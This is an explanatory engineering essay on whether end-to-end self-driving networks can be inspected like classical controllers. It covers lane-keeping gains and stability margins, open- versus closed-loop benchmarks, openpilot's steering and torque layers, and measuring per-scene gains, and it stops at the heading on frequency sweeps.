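# Can an end-to-end driving network be inspected and measured like a conventional control system?

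## What do engineers measure in a controller, and what is there to measure in a driving network?

An end-to-end driving network is a trained neural network that takes in sensor data, mostly camera images, and puts out a planned path or a control command for a car, with no hand-written stages in between. The older alternative is the modular pipeline, in which separate programs detect objects, locate the car, plan a path and steer along it. Stanley, the driverless car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, ran about thirty such modules in six layers, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020). Engineers can trace a fault in a modular system to a particular module, but a single network has few intermediate outputs to trace. A small network called ALVINN steered a test vehicle along public roads as early as the late 1980s, and Nvidia's PilotNet revived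 the end-to-end approach in 2016 with a much larger network.

An engineer who designs a conventional steering controller can name every number in it, calculate how the car will move, and state how far the controller or the car can change before the car starts to weave. Whether any of this carries over to a driving network depends on exactly what engineers measure, and a lane-keeping controller is small enough to show all of the measurements.

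### A controller with two numbers in it

Feedback, as Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, define it, is a situation in which two or more systems each influence the other. A car and its steering controller are such a pair. The steering moves the car, and the car's new position changes what the controller measures next. For a car that follows a straight lane, three equations describe the loop:

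y′ = vψ

ψ′ = vκ

κ = −k_y·y − k_ψ·ψ

Here y is the car's lateral offset from the lane centre in metres, ψ is its heading error (the angle between car and lane, in radians), v is its speed, and κ is the commanded curvature (one divided by the radius of the turn). A prime means a rate of change over time. So a car that points away from the lane drifts sideways, a car on a curve changes its heading, and the controller commands a curvature that counteracts both errors.

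The two constants k_y and k_ψ are the controller's gains. A gain is how much a controller's output changes per unit change in its input. Engineers can calculate the controller's response from these two numbers without driving the car. If k_y = 0.0004 per m² and k_ψ = 0.028 per m, the controller responds to an offset of one metre with a curve of 2,500 m radius, and to a heading error of one degree with a curve of about 2,050 m radius. A heading error of one degree therefore has the same effect as an offset of about 1.2 m.

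Combining the equations gives y″ + v·k_ψ·y′ + v²·k_y·y = 0, which at 30 m/s (108 km/h) becomes y″ + 0.84y′ + 0.36y = 0. This is the equation of a weight on a spring with a shock absorber. Its natural frequency is √0.36 = 0.6 radians per second, and its damping ratio is 0.84 / (2 × 0.6) = 0.7. With a damping ratio of 0, the car would weave from side to side forever. At 1 or above, a car that starts off-centre and parallel to the lane would return slowly without crossing the centre. At 0.7, it overshoots by about 5 cm for each metre of initial offset, roughly seven seconds after it starts, and then settles. This damping ratio is a common choice, and Åström and Murray's *Vehicle steering* (2019), a set of worked examples, arrives at the same value for a car at 30 m/s, with a natural frequency of 0.7 radians per second after conversion from its normalised units.

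The damping ratio is k_ψ / (2√k_y), which does not depend on speed, while the natural frequency is v√k_y, which is proportional to speed. At 15 m/s the same car is therefore equally well damped but responds half as quickly. A road test could confirm this at a few speeds, but the algebra establishes it for all speeds, as long as the equations describe the car.

### How much the loop can take

A stable loop can still be close to instability, so engineers also calculate stability margins: how much extra gain, phase lag or delay the loop can take before it becomes unstable. The calculation starts by cutting the loop at one point, on paper, and asking what happens to a sine wave that enters at the cut and travels round once. The loop transfer function L(s) gives the answer for every frequency ω, with s = iω. For the lane keeper it is

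L(s) = (0.84s + 0.36) / s².

The controller steers against the error, so it flips the wave's sign once each trip. The wave sustains itself if the rest of the loop returns it at its original size, shifted by half a cycle (180°). In complex numbers, that condition is L = −1, and the margins measure how far the loop is from it.

The phase margin is the extra lag that would bring the loop to −1 at the frequency where the wave returns at full size. For the lane keeper this happens at 0.93 radians per second, where the lag is 115°, so the phase margin is 65°. The delay margin is the smallest time delay that makes the loop unstable. A delay of τ seconds adds a lag of ωτ radians, and 65° is 1.14 radians, so the lane keeper's delay margin is about 1.14 / 0.93 = 1.2 s. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can rise before the loop goes unstable. Under these equations the lane keeper's gain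 has no upper limit, because its lag never reaches 180°.

The equations allow unlimited gain, which no real car could tolerate, because they leave out every delay. A camera needs time to expose and transmit a frame, a computer needs time to process it, and a steering motor needs time to turn the wheels. Suppose these delays total 0.3 s. They add 16° of lag at the critical frequency, which leaves a phase margin of about 49°. The lag now reaches 180° at 4.9 radians per second, where the wave returns at 0.17 of its size, so the gain margin is about 5.9.

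| | No delay | 0.3 s delay | Usual design range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase margin | 65° | 49° | 30°–60° |
| Gain margin | unlimited | 5.9 | 2–5 |
| Delay margin | 1.2 s | 0.9 s | – |
| Shortest distance of L from −1 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5–0.8 |

The usual ranges come from Åström and Murray, who also show why the last row is included. Their example loop has a gain margin of 266 and a phase margin of 70°, both excellent, but it oscillates badly because its Nyquist curve passes within 0.27 of −1 at a frequency where neither margin is measured. A good value on one measure can therefore be misleading even for a system with only a few known constants.

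### What the numbers rest on

All of these figures describe a model. The lane-keeping equations assume that the tyres do not slip, that angles are small, that speed is constant, that the car takes up the commanded curvature at once (or after a fixed delay) and that the controller knows y and ψ exactly. These assumptions are reasonable for gentle corrections, such as a one-metre offset, which calls for a sideways acceleration of 0.36 m/s², but they break down quite soon. According to the Åström and Murray examples, a steering angle of only 0.05 radians (about 3°) at 30 m/s would imply 15 m/s², one and a half times gravity, and the tyres would slide first. *Glass-Box Automated Driving*, by Bellone, Sell and Soe, likewise says that conventional controllers in general steer precisely and that an engineer can explain them fully, provided someone has a simplified physical model of the vehicle.

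A mathematical design method does not guarantee good margins either. The standard demonstration is Doyle's *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978), whose abstract reads, in full, "There are none." An LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) regulator combines the feedback rule that minimises a chosen cost with a Kalman filter, the best available estimator of whatever the sensors do not measure directly. Control theorists already knew that the feedback rule alone, with every state measured, guarantees 60° of phase margin and a factor of two in gain. Doyle showed that no guarantee survives once the filter is added, using a counterexample with two states, one input and one output. With both of its design parameters set to 1, a rise in gain of about 6 per cent makes the loop unstable, and larger parameters make the margin arbitrarily small. He advised testing the margins of each design separately.

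The result matters for driving networks because they are also produced by optimisation. Training minimises the difference between the network's path and a human driver's, or maximises some score. Optimality did not guarantee a margin even in Doyle's linear system, where every equation was known, so a low training error is not evidence that a network has one.

### The parts of a driving network

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls any system end-to-end if training optimises the mapping from driving inputs to a driving action or motion plan, even if the network also computes maps or lists of objects along the way. Most designs share three parts. An image encoder converts camera frames into arrays of numbers. Further layers condense these arrays, together with the car's speed and route instruction, into one or more hidden vectors. An output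 head then converts the hidden vectors into a path or a command. The numbers the network computes while processing an input are called its activations. They change with every frame, while the weights, which are the constants in the network's arithmetic, stay fixed after training.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately simple example that shows every stage from image to path. A pre-trained vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another, encodes the frame from a single front camera. The car's recent motion and its route intent (left, right or straight on) set the starting value of a single vector of 384 numbers. Four more transformer blocks then update this vector with information from the image patches. The output head uses the vector's final value to produce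 a set of candidate paths, each a series of speeds and turning rates, and a simple motion model converts these into positions on the road. A scoring head scores each candidate, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

Despite its plain design, the network performs well. On a Waymo dataset of rare and difficult scenes, its paths lay on average 1.40 m from those the human drivers took, slightly closer than those of three established designs. It is also convenient to inspect, because everything that shapes the candidate paths must pass through those 384 numbers. Its last step, the motion model, is the same kind of equation as y′ = vψ and just as easy to read, but the steps before it are difficult.

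This network is a trajectory scorer. It proposes many paths, scores each and follows the best. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) describes DrivoR, a similar network that uses several cameras and whose scoring stage predicts separate sub-scores for qualities such as safety, comfort and efficiency. DriveSTA, the network in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), selects among 64 candidate paths, each made of eight positions half a second apart. Older networks such as PilotNet output a steering command directly, and others output a single path.

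The choice of output affects what an engineer can measure. Guan and colleagues point out that direct commands are hard to check before the car carries them out, whereas a path can be checked for collisions or for leaving the road before a conventional controller follows it. Scoring candidate paths also avoids a failure of single-path networks, which can average two good options (pass the obstacle on the left, pass it on the right) into a bad one. But scoring makes gain harder to define. A network that outputs one command usually responds to a small shift of the car with a small change of command, and the ratio of that change to the shift is a meaningful measure of gain. In a scorer, the same shift may move the winning path slightly, or it may change which of two candidates with nearly equal scores wins, making the commanded curvature jump. The ratio then depends on the size of the shift tested.

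### Why the weights do not contain a steering gain

The owner of such a network can read all its weights from a file and log any activation, but no place in the file corresponds to k_ψ.

The lane keeper multiplies heading error by one constant, whereas the network never receives heading error as a number. When the car rotates by a degree, the whole camera image shifts, and the change affects the planned path through every image patch and every layer. One matrix that maps a vector of 384 numbers to another of the same length holds 147,456 weights, and a transformer block contains several matrices. A single neuron also often responds to several unrelated things, as Gagvani and colleagues and *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) both explain, probably because networks learn more features than they have dimensions and store them in overlapping patterns. Changing one weight would slightly alter the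 network's response to heading, along with its response to many other things.

The network still responds to heading error, and an engineer can measure that response in a given scene by turning the car one degree and recording how much the steering command changes. The result is a property of the entire network in that scene. The engineer has to measure it, whereas the designer of the lane keeper chose it.

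### Testing with the loop open and with it closed

"Open loop" has two related meanings. Control engineers use it for a system whose feedback loop has been cut, as in the calculation of L(s) above. Driving researchers use it for a kind of test, which *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) defines as replaying recorded driving and measuring how closely the network imitates the expert. The network's commands have no effect on which images it receives next. In a closed-loop test, the commands move the car, in a simulator or on a road, and so determine the next image.

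An open-loop test can miss a serious fault in the lane keeper. Suppose k_ψ is set to zero and the controller is tested on a recording of a careful driver on a straight road. Offset and heading error stay close to zero throughout, so the controller commands almost the same curvature as the intact one and scores almost as well. In closed loop, its equation is y″ + 0.36y = 0, which has no damping, so the car weaves indefinitely. Any delay in the loop makes the weaving grow.

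Something similar happens to current networks. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 269 ordinary turns at junctions, taken from three simulators (HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey) that rebuild photorealistic scenes from real driving logs. It compares the results with those from NAVSIM, the main benchmark developers use to compare such models, which scores a four-second plan made from one recorded moment. On NAVSIM's own turns, under a strict rule, the plans of four leading networks succeeded in 86–95 per cent of cases. In closed loop on the simulators' turns, under a more lenient rule, the same networks passed 9–68 per cent, depending on the network and the simulator. Replays of the human drives passed 88–100 per cent. Traffic seldom caused the networks' failures, since the car hit no other vehicle in nine out of ten of them.

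Gao and colleagues trace the gap to the states that NAVSIM tests. Its recorded frames lie on a human driver's path, and the extra views in its second version lie near that path. Imitation learning trains on these same states. When a network drives by itself, its small errors lead it to positions that appear in neither the test data nor the training data. Tampuu and colleagues discuss this problem as distribution shift.

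Two interventions narrowed down the cause. In the first, Gao and colleagues chose turns that a network normally passed and rotated the car by 4° at the entry to the junction. Of the three networks they tried, one then failed 3 of 17 turns, another 5 of 27 and the third 14 of 44, each for rotations to one side only. A sideways shift of 5 cm caused 1 failure in 176 runs, but this is weak evidence about the effect of position because the shift is a much smaller disturbance. Under the lane keeper's gains, 4° of heading error requires as much steering as 4.9 m of offset. In the second intervention, they chose failed turns and rotated each planned path by the car's current heading error, typically less than 2°. This rescued 36 of 71 turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued 3.

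A control engineer would suspect that the heading gain is too low inside junctions. The experiments are consistent with this but do not prove it, because the harmful direction differed between networks and Gao and colleagues do not establish what inside a network makes the correction too small.

Open-loop scores have some value. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results on NAVSIM with those on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 simulated routes, and found a rank correlation of 0.90, although some methods changed places. But only eight methods had complete results on both, and NAVSIM's collision measure alone correlated at just 0.45. Even if the ranking is correct, every method on the list could drive badly. The ranking also does not always hold. Of the four networks with a score on NAVSIM's second version, Gao and colleagues found that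 the one with the highest score passed 9 per cent of the AlpaSim turns and the one with the lowest passed 54 per cent. Part of that gap is due to the lower-scoring network's developers having already used AlpaSim and reported results on it. On Odyssey, which none of the developers had used, the lower-scoring network still led by 41 per cent to 33.

Closed-loop results need a different kind of care because they depend on the simulator and the path-following controller as well as the network. When Gao and colleagues replaced the controller on Odyssey with one of the type used in AlpaSim, their own network passed half as many turns. A pass rate is also calculated from a sample of drives. Unlike a gain margin of 5.9, it doesn't show how much worse the conditions could become before the next turn fails.

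### Four tests of a signal

An engineer who wants to know why a network-driven car behaves as it does, or how safely it drives, can examine many signals, such as an activation, a confidence value, a measured gain or a written reason. The lane keeper's k_ψ is useful to compare them with because it has four properties, any of which a network's signal may have without the others.

The constant is *readable* because it has a known meaning, the curvature per radian of heading error. A number in the network's 384-number hidden vector has no such meaning until someone establishes one. The constant is *used*, since changing it changes the driving. In a network this has to be tested separately, because an activation may track something real, such as rain, without affecting the steering. The constant is *dependable* because it stays the same whatever else changes, whether the car is on a wet road,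 in a tunnel or in a junction. The planning skill that networks show on recorded turns is not dependable in this sense, because it breaks down when the networks make small errors of their own. Finally, the constant is *bounded* by a guaranteed limit. Given the model of the car and a delay of 0.3 s, the controller's gains can together rise by a factor of 5.9 before the loop becomes unstable.

Doyle's regulator shows that a controller can have some of these properties without the others. Every constant in it is readable, in use and the same from one day to the next, but its bound may be 6 per cent or practically zero. For networks, the bound is also the hardest property to obtain. Engineers have to derive it from a model of the car and a model of the network's response, both of which must hold on the road, because no amount of test driving will produce one.

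## Which parts of a network-driven car still have gains and delays that can be read?

When a driving network outputs a path or a curvature, other software has to convert that request into a torque on the steering column. That software can be an ordinary controller with constants that an engineer can look up. In openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from comma.ai, readers can see where the network ends and such a controller begins, because the code is public and the release notes, which reached version 0.11.2 in October 2026, record each move of the boundary. Owners mount a small device with cameras behind the windscreen, and it steers, accelerates and brakes through the car's own electronics while the driver supervises. By comma.ai's count, more than 30,000 cars use its devices, which work with over 350 car models. These models respond differently to the same steering command,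 so something between the network and the wheels has to allow for the differences.

### How the boundary moved

In early versions, the network located the lane lines and suggested a path, and a model-predictive controller (MPC) calculated how to reach it. An MPC uses equations of the car's motion to find the steering movements that minimize a cost function over the next few seconds, carries out the first movement and repeats the calculation. An engineer writes the cost function as a formula with a weight for each thing to avoid, such as distance from the path or abrupt steering. These weights are as readable as the lane keeper's k_y and k_ψ. When comma.ai stopped using lane lines for steering altogether, in release 0.8.15 (2022), it also changed the planner's cost function to reduce "ping-pong", a drift from one side of the lane to the other and back.

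Release 0.9.5 (2023) removed the steering MPC from the car, after which it ran only during training, to produce the paths the network learned to imitate. In 0.9.6 (2024), the network began to output a single number for steering, the desired curvature (the lane keeper's κ). Version 0.9.7 added past curvature to the network's inputs, which made steering smoother and more accurate, according to comma.ai's version list, *Releases*.

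In 2025 comma.ai removed the MPC from training as well, replacing it with a larger network called a world model. As the company explains in *openpilot 0.10*, its earlier networks predicted where a human driver would be, which is usually not quite where the car is. The MPC had to bridge the difference, and engineers had to tune how aggressively it did so. The world model predicts the next camera images from earlier images and the car's movements. During training it is also given later parts of the recording, so it can supply a path from the car's present position to the place the human driver reached. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes the method.

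At that stage the training images still came from an older simulator that shifted real camera frames geometrically. It could imitate only small changes of speed, and comma.ai reports in *openpilot 0.11* that networks trained in it did not reliably settle at a reasonable speed on the highway. Since version 0.11 (2026), the world model has generated the images too.

| Release | Network's steering output | Where the steering MPC runs |
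|---|---|---|
| 0.8.15 (2022) | the path a human would drive | in the car |
| 0.9.5 (2023) | a path the car can follow as it stands | in training |
| 0.9.6 (2024) | desired curvature | in training |
| 0.10 (2025) | desired curvature | nowhere (a world model supplies the training paths) |
| 0.11 (2026) | desired curvature | nowhere (the world model also supplies the images) |

If a car weaved in version 0.8.15, an engineer could change a cost weight and drive again. From 0.9.5 until 0.10, the engineer also had to retrain the network after changing the weight. Since 0.10, no written weight sets how firmly the car steers back to its path, so an engineer can only find that out by measuring it.

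### A hand-written rule for the car ahead

Speed control has kept more of its classical parts. In openpilot's Experimental mode, the network chooses the speed. In the default mode, Chill, a classical policy keeps a set speed and a distance from the vehicle in front. This policy is no longer wholly hand-written, because since version 0.9.8 (2025) the network's predictions of when a human would press the pedals can limit acceleration, for instance as the car approaches a traffic light.

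The rule for following a lead vehicle can be read, but it acts on the network's estimate of whether there is one. Before version 0.10, comma.ai left out 78 per cent of low-speed frames when it trained the network to make this estimate. It cut the share to 52 per cent, then ran 25 scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA in which the car approaches a stopped vehicle at various speeds, and plotted the network's reported probability of a lead in each. The curves show how confidently the network detects the stopped vehicle, but not whether the car stops in time.

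The lead-vehicle output that serves adaptive cruise control was still part of the design in late 2026. *Lao Siji* (2026), a research project that adds route-following to openpilot, builds on a production network called Cinque that has this output. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation after five crashes into stopped vehicles, in which three people died and 11 were injured. Opening an investigation does not establish the cause. Such a crash could begin with the detection, the cruise-control rule, the brakes or an inattentive driver, and only the rule can be checked by reading it.

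### From a curvature to a torque

Below the boundary, the first step calculates lateral acceleration as speed squared times curvature, so a curve of 2,500 m radius at 30 m/s requires 0.36 m/s². The second step, from acceleration to steering torque, depends on the tyres. The road pushes sideways on each front tyre at a point slightly behind the tyre's centre, and the force multiplied by that distance is the torque the steering has to overcome. comma.ai treats the distance as constant for a given car, so the torque is proportional to lateral acceleration, after a correction for banked roads, and does not depend separately on speed or steering angle.

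Since 0.8.15 openpilot has used this relation in a torque controller. Without its limits and filters, the controller is roughly

u = (a − g·sin φ + k_p·e + k_i·∫e dt) / F + f

Here u is the torque command as a fraction of the maximum, a is the requested lateral acceleration, g is gravity and φ is the bank of the road, positive where gravity helps the turn. The error e is the requested acceleration minus the measured one. F is the lateral acceleration the car produces per unit of torque, and f is an allowance for steering friction.

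The terms without e are the feedforward, the torque that the controller calculates from the physics and applies regardless of error. The terms with k_p and k_i are the feedback, which corrects the remaining error in proportion to its current size and its accumulated total. If F is 2 m/s², the 2,500 m curve on a level road takes 0.18 of the maximum torque, plus friction.

An engineer can calculate a margin for this inner loop. Suppose k_p is 0.5, k_i is 0.5 per second, and the car responds exactly as F predicts after a delay of 0.3 s. The loop transfer function is then

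L(s) = r·(0.5 + 0.5/s)·e^(−0.3s)

where r is the car's true F divided by the F stored in the software. With r = 1, the lag reaches 180° at 10.1 radians per second, where a wave returns at half its size, so the gain margin is 2. A car that turned twice as sharply per unit of torque as the software assumed would be at the edge of instability.

The stored F therefore has to be about right, and one value per car model is not enough. In *openpilot 0.9.0*, comma.ai lists tyre wear, tyre pressure, road quality and the steering column among the things that change F and the friction. Since that release, a program called torqued has learned both values for each car while the car is being driven.

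An early version of its code collects pairs of torque and lateral acceleration only when openpilot has been steering for two seconds without the driver intervening, the car is travelling above 15 m/s, and lateral acceleration is no more than 1 m/s². Once it has 4,000 points spread over eight ranges of torque, it fits a straight line by total least squares, a method that allows for noise in both quantities. The slope gives F, and the scatter around the line gives the friction. The code then restricts F to within 30 per cent of the value comma.ai stored for that car model, and friction to within 50 per cent.

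F does well on the four tests of a signal. It has a physical meaning, the controller uses it, and the software updates it as the tyres wear. Its bound is weaker than it looks, because the 30 per cent limit applies only to the stored number, and the car's actual response can change by more. The software also learns F in gentle curves at speed, but the controller may need it in a tight, slow one. *commaSteeringControl* (2023), comma.ai's description of a dataset of steering measurements, reports that on some cars the relation between torque and acceleration is nonlinear and changes with speed. On many cars the power-steering computer smooths the command before acting on it, so the response also depends on recent commands. On a few models, two cars with different power-steering software behave very differently.

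The constants can nonetheless be read and altered. The documentation of sunnypilot, a modified version of openpilot maintained by other developers, lists several of them, including a friction look-ahead that rises from 1.4 s at 9 m/s to 2.0 s at 30 m/s. Cars that accept a steering angle instead of a torque, such as Teslas, are less open to inspection and alteration, because the carmaker's own steering computer closes the inner loop with gains that openpilot does not hold.

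### The delay

Delay reduces phase margin. The lane keeper described earlier has a phase margin of 65° and loses 5.3° of it for each additional 0.1 s of delay. According to *Adaptive Actuator Delay Compensation for a Vehicle Lateral Control System* (2023), lag in the steering actuator causes oscillation, reduced margins and, in some cases, instability.

The early version of torqued assumed a fixed delay for each car model plus 0.2 s. The later program lagd measures the delay on the individual car, as the time the car takes to reach the lateral acceleration openpilot commanded. In *openpilot 0.9.9*, comma.ai defines this delay to include processing time, steering actuator delay and the lag of the car's response. The delay differs between models and even between cars of the same model.

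In 0.9.9 (2025), lagd computed its estimates, but nothing used them. comma.ai checked data from its users' cars, found that the estimates converged reliably, and began using them in 0.10.

The torque learner needs the delay in order to match each torque with the acceleration it caused. The driving network also depends on the delay, because the curvature it requests has to suit the road at the moment the car begins to follow that curvature. At 30 m/s, if the stored delay is 0.1 s too short, the car is 3 m further along the road than intended when the steering takes effect.

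Engineers can also shorten the delay. In version 0.9.8, comma.ai moved image processing to a dedicated part of the chip. This cut the delay by 10 ms, which would reduce the lane keeper's phase lag by about half a degree.

### Testing and repairing the layer

Because the layer takes a number as its input, engineers can test it without the network. A 2026 release added scripted manoeuvres for a straight, level road. At 20 and 30 mph, openpilot commands steps of 0.5 m/s² to each side and a sine wave of 1.0 m/s² with a two-second period, three times each, and records the car's response. These are standard step and frequency-response tests in control engineering. A pure delay of 0.3 s would appear in the sine test as a phase shift of 54°. In comma.ai's example at 30 mph, a Tesla Model Y follows the wave closely, while a Kia EV6 reaches the limit on how fast its steering may move. This limit affects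 large movements more than small ones, so no single gain or delay fully describes the Kia.

Road-testing every change on every car model would take too long, and comma.ai had been receiving proposals supported only by the claim that the steering "felt better". With 0.9.6 it therefore introduced MLControlsSim, a neural network that simulates the steering response and is based on the design of the language model GPT-2. It takes the recent speed, road bank, acceleration and steering commands and predicts the car's next lateral acceleration. That prediction becomes part of the next input, so a controller can steer the simulated car in closed loop. The training data came from the same steering dataset, about 12,500 hours of driving with openpilot engaged.

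The first use was the Chevrolet Bolt, whose response to torque is nonlinear. comma.ai compared a linear feedforward, a hand-chosen curve and a small four-layer network in the simulator. The network did best, and after comma.ai shipped it to users of the development version, data from their cars also showed an improvement in turns. So a learned part can also sit below the boundary. This small network is far easier to inspect than a driving network because it has a few physical inputs and one output, and an engineer can plot its torque against acceleration at any speed.

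comma.ai found that the simulator does not reproduce fast oscillations correctly, because drivers usually switch openpilot off when the wheel starts to shake, so the recordings contain few examples. A controller could therefore pass in the simulator and still have almost no stability margin on the road. The scripted manoeuvres are better evidence of that margin.

When cars oscillated or overshot, engineers could often deal with the problem in this layer. Release 0.10 eliminated a steering-wheel oscillation on the highway in a family of Hyundai cars and reduced overshoot at high speed in the Ford Bronco Sport. comma.ai doesn't describe either change in its notes, but it lists both under opendbc, the code that connects openpilot to particular cars and is separate from the driving network.

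A better-documented fault occurred in Toyotas, where the car's computer often braked harder than openpilot had requested, making stop-and-go traffic uncomfortable. In openpilot 0.9.8, comma.ai added a derivative term, which responds to how fast a quantity is changing. The term was meant to prevent the overshoot by reducing the braking request as the car neared its target.

Large carmakers make the same kind of repair. General Motors' workshop bulletin *Steering Wheel Oscillation while in Super Cruise Mode* (2025) covers certain 2024 and 2025 models that wandered in the lane and whose steering wheels oscillated while the company's hands-free system was on. The suspected cause was an overly strong lane-keeping response, meaning too much gain, and the fix was to reprogram the power steering.

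### What the requested curvature leaves out

Every measurement in this layer starts from the curvature that the network requests. The log can record that the network requested 0.0004 per metre at 30 m/s and that the car reached a lateral acceleration of 0.36 m/s², along with the delay and the torque used. An engineer can use these values to locate a fault. If the car drifts left while the network requests a straight line, the cause is in the torque controller or the car, but if the network requests the drift, adjusting F or k_p will not correct it.

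The log does not show the reason for a request. A curvature of 0.0004 per metre is right for a bend of 2,500 m radius, but it is also the lane keeper's correction for a car one metre off-centre on a straight road. It could equally be the start of a swerve around a parked lorry, or a mistake. A handful of constants describes each car below the boundary, whereas *Lao Siji* reports that Cinque, above it, has 352.9 million weights in its image encoder and another 16.2 million in the part that plans. The lane lines on openpilot's screen do not show the reason either, because the driving policy does not use them.

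An engineer also can't treat the two sides of the boundary as independent. The network depends on the measured delay, and comma.ai trains it with deliberate errors in lag and steering so that it tolerates imperfect cars. The loop that keeps the car in its lane runs through the camera, the network, the torque controller and the car, and the car can weave even when the torque controller follows every request accurately. To calculate the loop's phase margin, an engineer needs the response of each part. They can get F and the delay from openpilot's lower layer, but they still lack the network's equivalents of k_y and k_ψ.

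## Can a gain and a margin be measured for the network itself?

The designer of the lane keeper chose k_y and k_ψ. For a network, an engineer can measure the equivalent numbers one scene at a time, using a simulator that can draw the road from places the car never visited. The engineer takes a scene in which the car drives steadily and records the curvature the network commands. The engineer then moves the simulated car 0.2 m to the left and records the new command. Finally, the engineer returns the car to its original position, points it 0.01 radians (about 0.6°) to the left, and records the command again.

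Dividing each change in the network's commanded curvature by the small change in the car's position or heading that caused it gives a local gain for that scene. With their signs reversed, the position and heading gains have the same units and meaning as k_y and k_ψ.

If the network outputs a path, the measurement also depends on the controller, the software that follows the path. Gao and colleagues found that AlpaSim's controller, which follows the part of the path between one and two seconds ahead, carries out more of each correction than Odyssey's, which follows the first second. The same network therefore has a higher gain with AlpaSim's controller.

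The redrawn image also has to be accurate. Images from comma.ai's older, geometric simulator contained visual flaws that varied with the size of the shift. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* explains that networks learned to infer the shift from these flaws instead of from the road. A gain measured on such images might disappear on a real road. The company's world model tends to shift the view too little. When comma.ai commanded a sideways move of 0.5 m and estimated the actual move from the generated images, the average over 1,500 runs was smaller. An engineer who divided by the commanded shift would therefore underestimate the gain. A second camera mounted to one side of the car avoids both problems because it records a real view from a shifted position, but it only provides that one shift.

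### Why the pixel gradient is a different number

Deep-learning software can calculate how the command would change if any single pixel became slightly brighter. It is tempting to treat this gradient as the gain, since it is also a ratio of output to input, but the input is a different one. If f is the network and I_p the brightness of pixel p, the gain for a sideways shift is

dκ/dy = Σ (∂f/∂I_p) · (∂I_p/∂y)

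summed over all pixels. The gradient supplies only the first factor. The second is the change in each pixel when the car moves, which depends on the road and the camera and is nowhere in the network.

A small driving network that takes a colour image of 258 by 66 pixels has 51,084 such gradients. Moving the car changes many pixels at once, so the gain depends on the sum of each gradient multiplied by the change in its pixel value. A reflection on the bonnet may have a large gradient but contribute nothing to the gain, because it stays in the same place in the image when the car shifts. Thousands of small terms along a lane marking may add up to a strong response or cancel out. Redrawing the scene from the car's new position captures the combined effect of all these changes.

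### An example with two scenes

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the car travels at 30 m/s. In the first scene, a 0.2 m shift to the left changes the commanded curvature by −0.00008 per metre, and a turn of 0.01 radians to the left changes it by −0.00028 per metre. Dividing the size of each change by the size of the shift or turn that caused it gives 0.0004 per m² and 0.028 per m, which are the lane keeper's gains. In the second scene, perhaps a stretch with worn markings, the response to the shift is the same, but the response to the turn is half as large.

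| | First scene | Second scene |
|---|---|---|
| Change in curvature for a 0.2 m shift | −0.00008 per m | −0.00008 per m |
| Change in curvature for a 0.01 rad turn | −0.00028 per m | −0.00014 per m |
| Damping ratio | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Overshoot per metre of initial offset | 5 cm | 31 cm |
| Phase margin, no delay | 65° | 38° |
| Phase margin, 0.3 s delay | 49° | 27° |
| Shortest distance of L from −1, 0.3 s delay | 0.75 | 0.46 |
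| Gain margin, 0.3 s delay | 5.9 | 10.8 |

With the delay included, the second scene falls below the usual design range for both phase margin and distance from −1. But its gain margin improves, because a weaker heading response also lowers the loop's total gain at high frequencies. An engineer who checked only the gain margin would conclude that the second scene was safer.

The weights are identical in both columns, so a margin applies to one scene rather than to the network as a whole. An engineer can measure thousands of scenes and report how the margins are distributed, but an unmeasured scene could still have a lower margin than any of them. Each margin also holds only if the gains stay constant while the car responds. In the second scene, one full weave takes about 11 seconds, during which the car travels about 335 m and passes through scenes with different gains.

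Real networks respond differently in different conditions. Gao and colleagues changed the turn command given to DrivoR, the trajectory scorer described earlier. Below 3 m/s, this moved its plan by 15° or more in a quarter of cases. At the junctions it failed to take, which it reached at a median speed of 8.6 m/s, the plan moved that much in 1 per cent of steps.

### What breaks the linear picture

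The calculation treats the network as a controller that reacts to the current image in proportion to the error, but most networks also use earlier frames. openpilot's policy reads two seconds of image features, so if only the latest frame is shifted, the car appears to have jumped sideways. To measure the response to a steady offset, the engineer has to shift the whole history. Gao and colleagues did this in tests that started cars just before a junction. They fed each network two seconds of earlier driving with the offset already applied. The outcome agreed with a full drive in 10 of 12 cases with that history and in 7 to 9 without it. The difference is in the expected direction, but it comes from very few cases.

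Saturation is easier to detect. If a network with a gain of 0.0004 per m² never commands a correction above 0.001 per metre at some speed, it commands the same correction for every offset beyond 2.5 m, so the measured gain falls as the test shift grows beyond that distance.

A trajectory scorer's output can change abruptly when a different candidate path takes first place. Suppose a 0.1 m shift leaves the top path unchanged, but at 0.2 m a path around a parked van wins and the curvature changes by 0.004 per metre. Dividing the curvature change by the shift gives a gain of 0.02 per m², fifty times the lane keeper's, but this figure reflects only how close the two paths' scores were. Networks that choose from a fixed list of movements have a related problem. AutoVLA, a language model that plans in half-second movements from such a list, can respond to a small shift only by choosing a different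 entry, so its gain may be zero for one shift and very large for a slightly bigger one.

Repeating the measurement with several shifts to each side, say 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 m, tests the linear calculation. If the ratios agree, the calculation is reasonable around that scene. Otherwise, there is no single gain to use in it.

Some networks' plans also vary too much for a single reading to reliably show the response to a small shift. In junctions, the point three seconds ahead on AutoVLA's plan moved by a median of 0.30 m from one plan to the next on Odyssey and 0.66 m on AlpaSim. For garage, a network that outputs a single path, the figures were 0.08 m and 0.12 m. AutoVLA's ordinary variation could hide the response to a 0.2 m shift unless the engineer averaged many readings. Inconsistency between successive paths can destabilise the control input, according to *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs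 in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026). In Gao and colleagues' tests, though, AutoVLA's plans moved no more in failed turns than in successful ones.

### Sweeping the frequency

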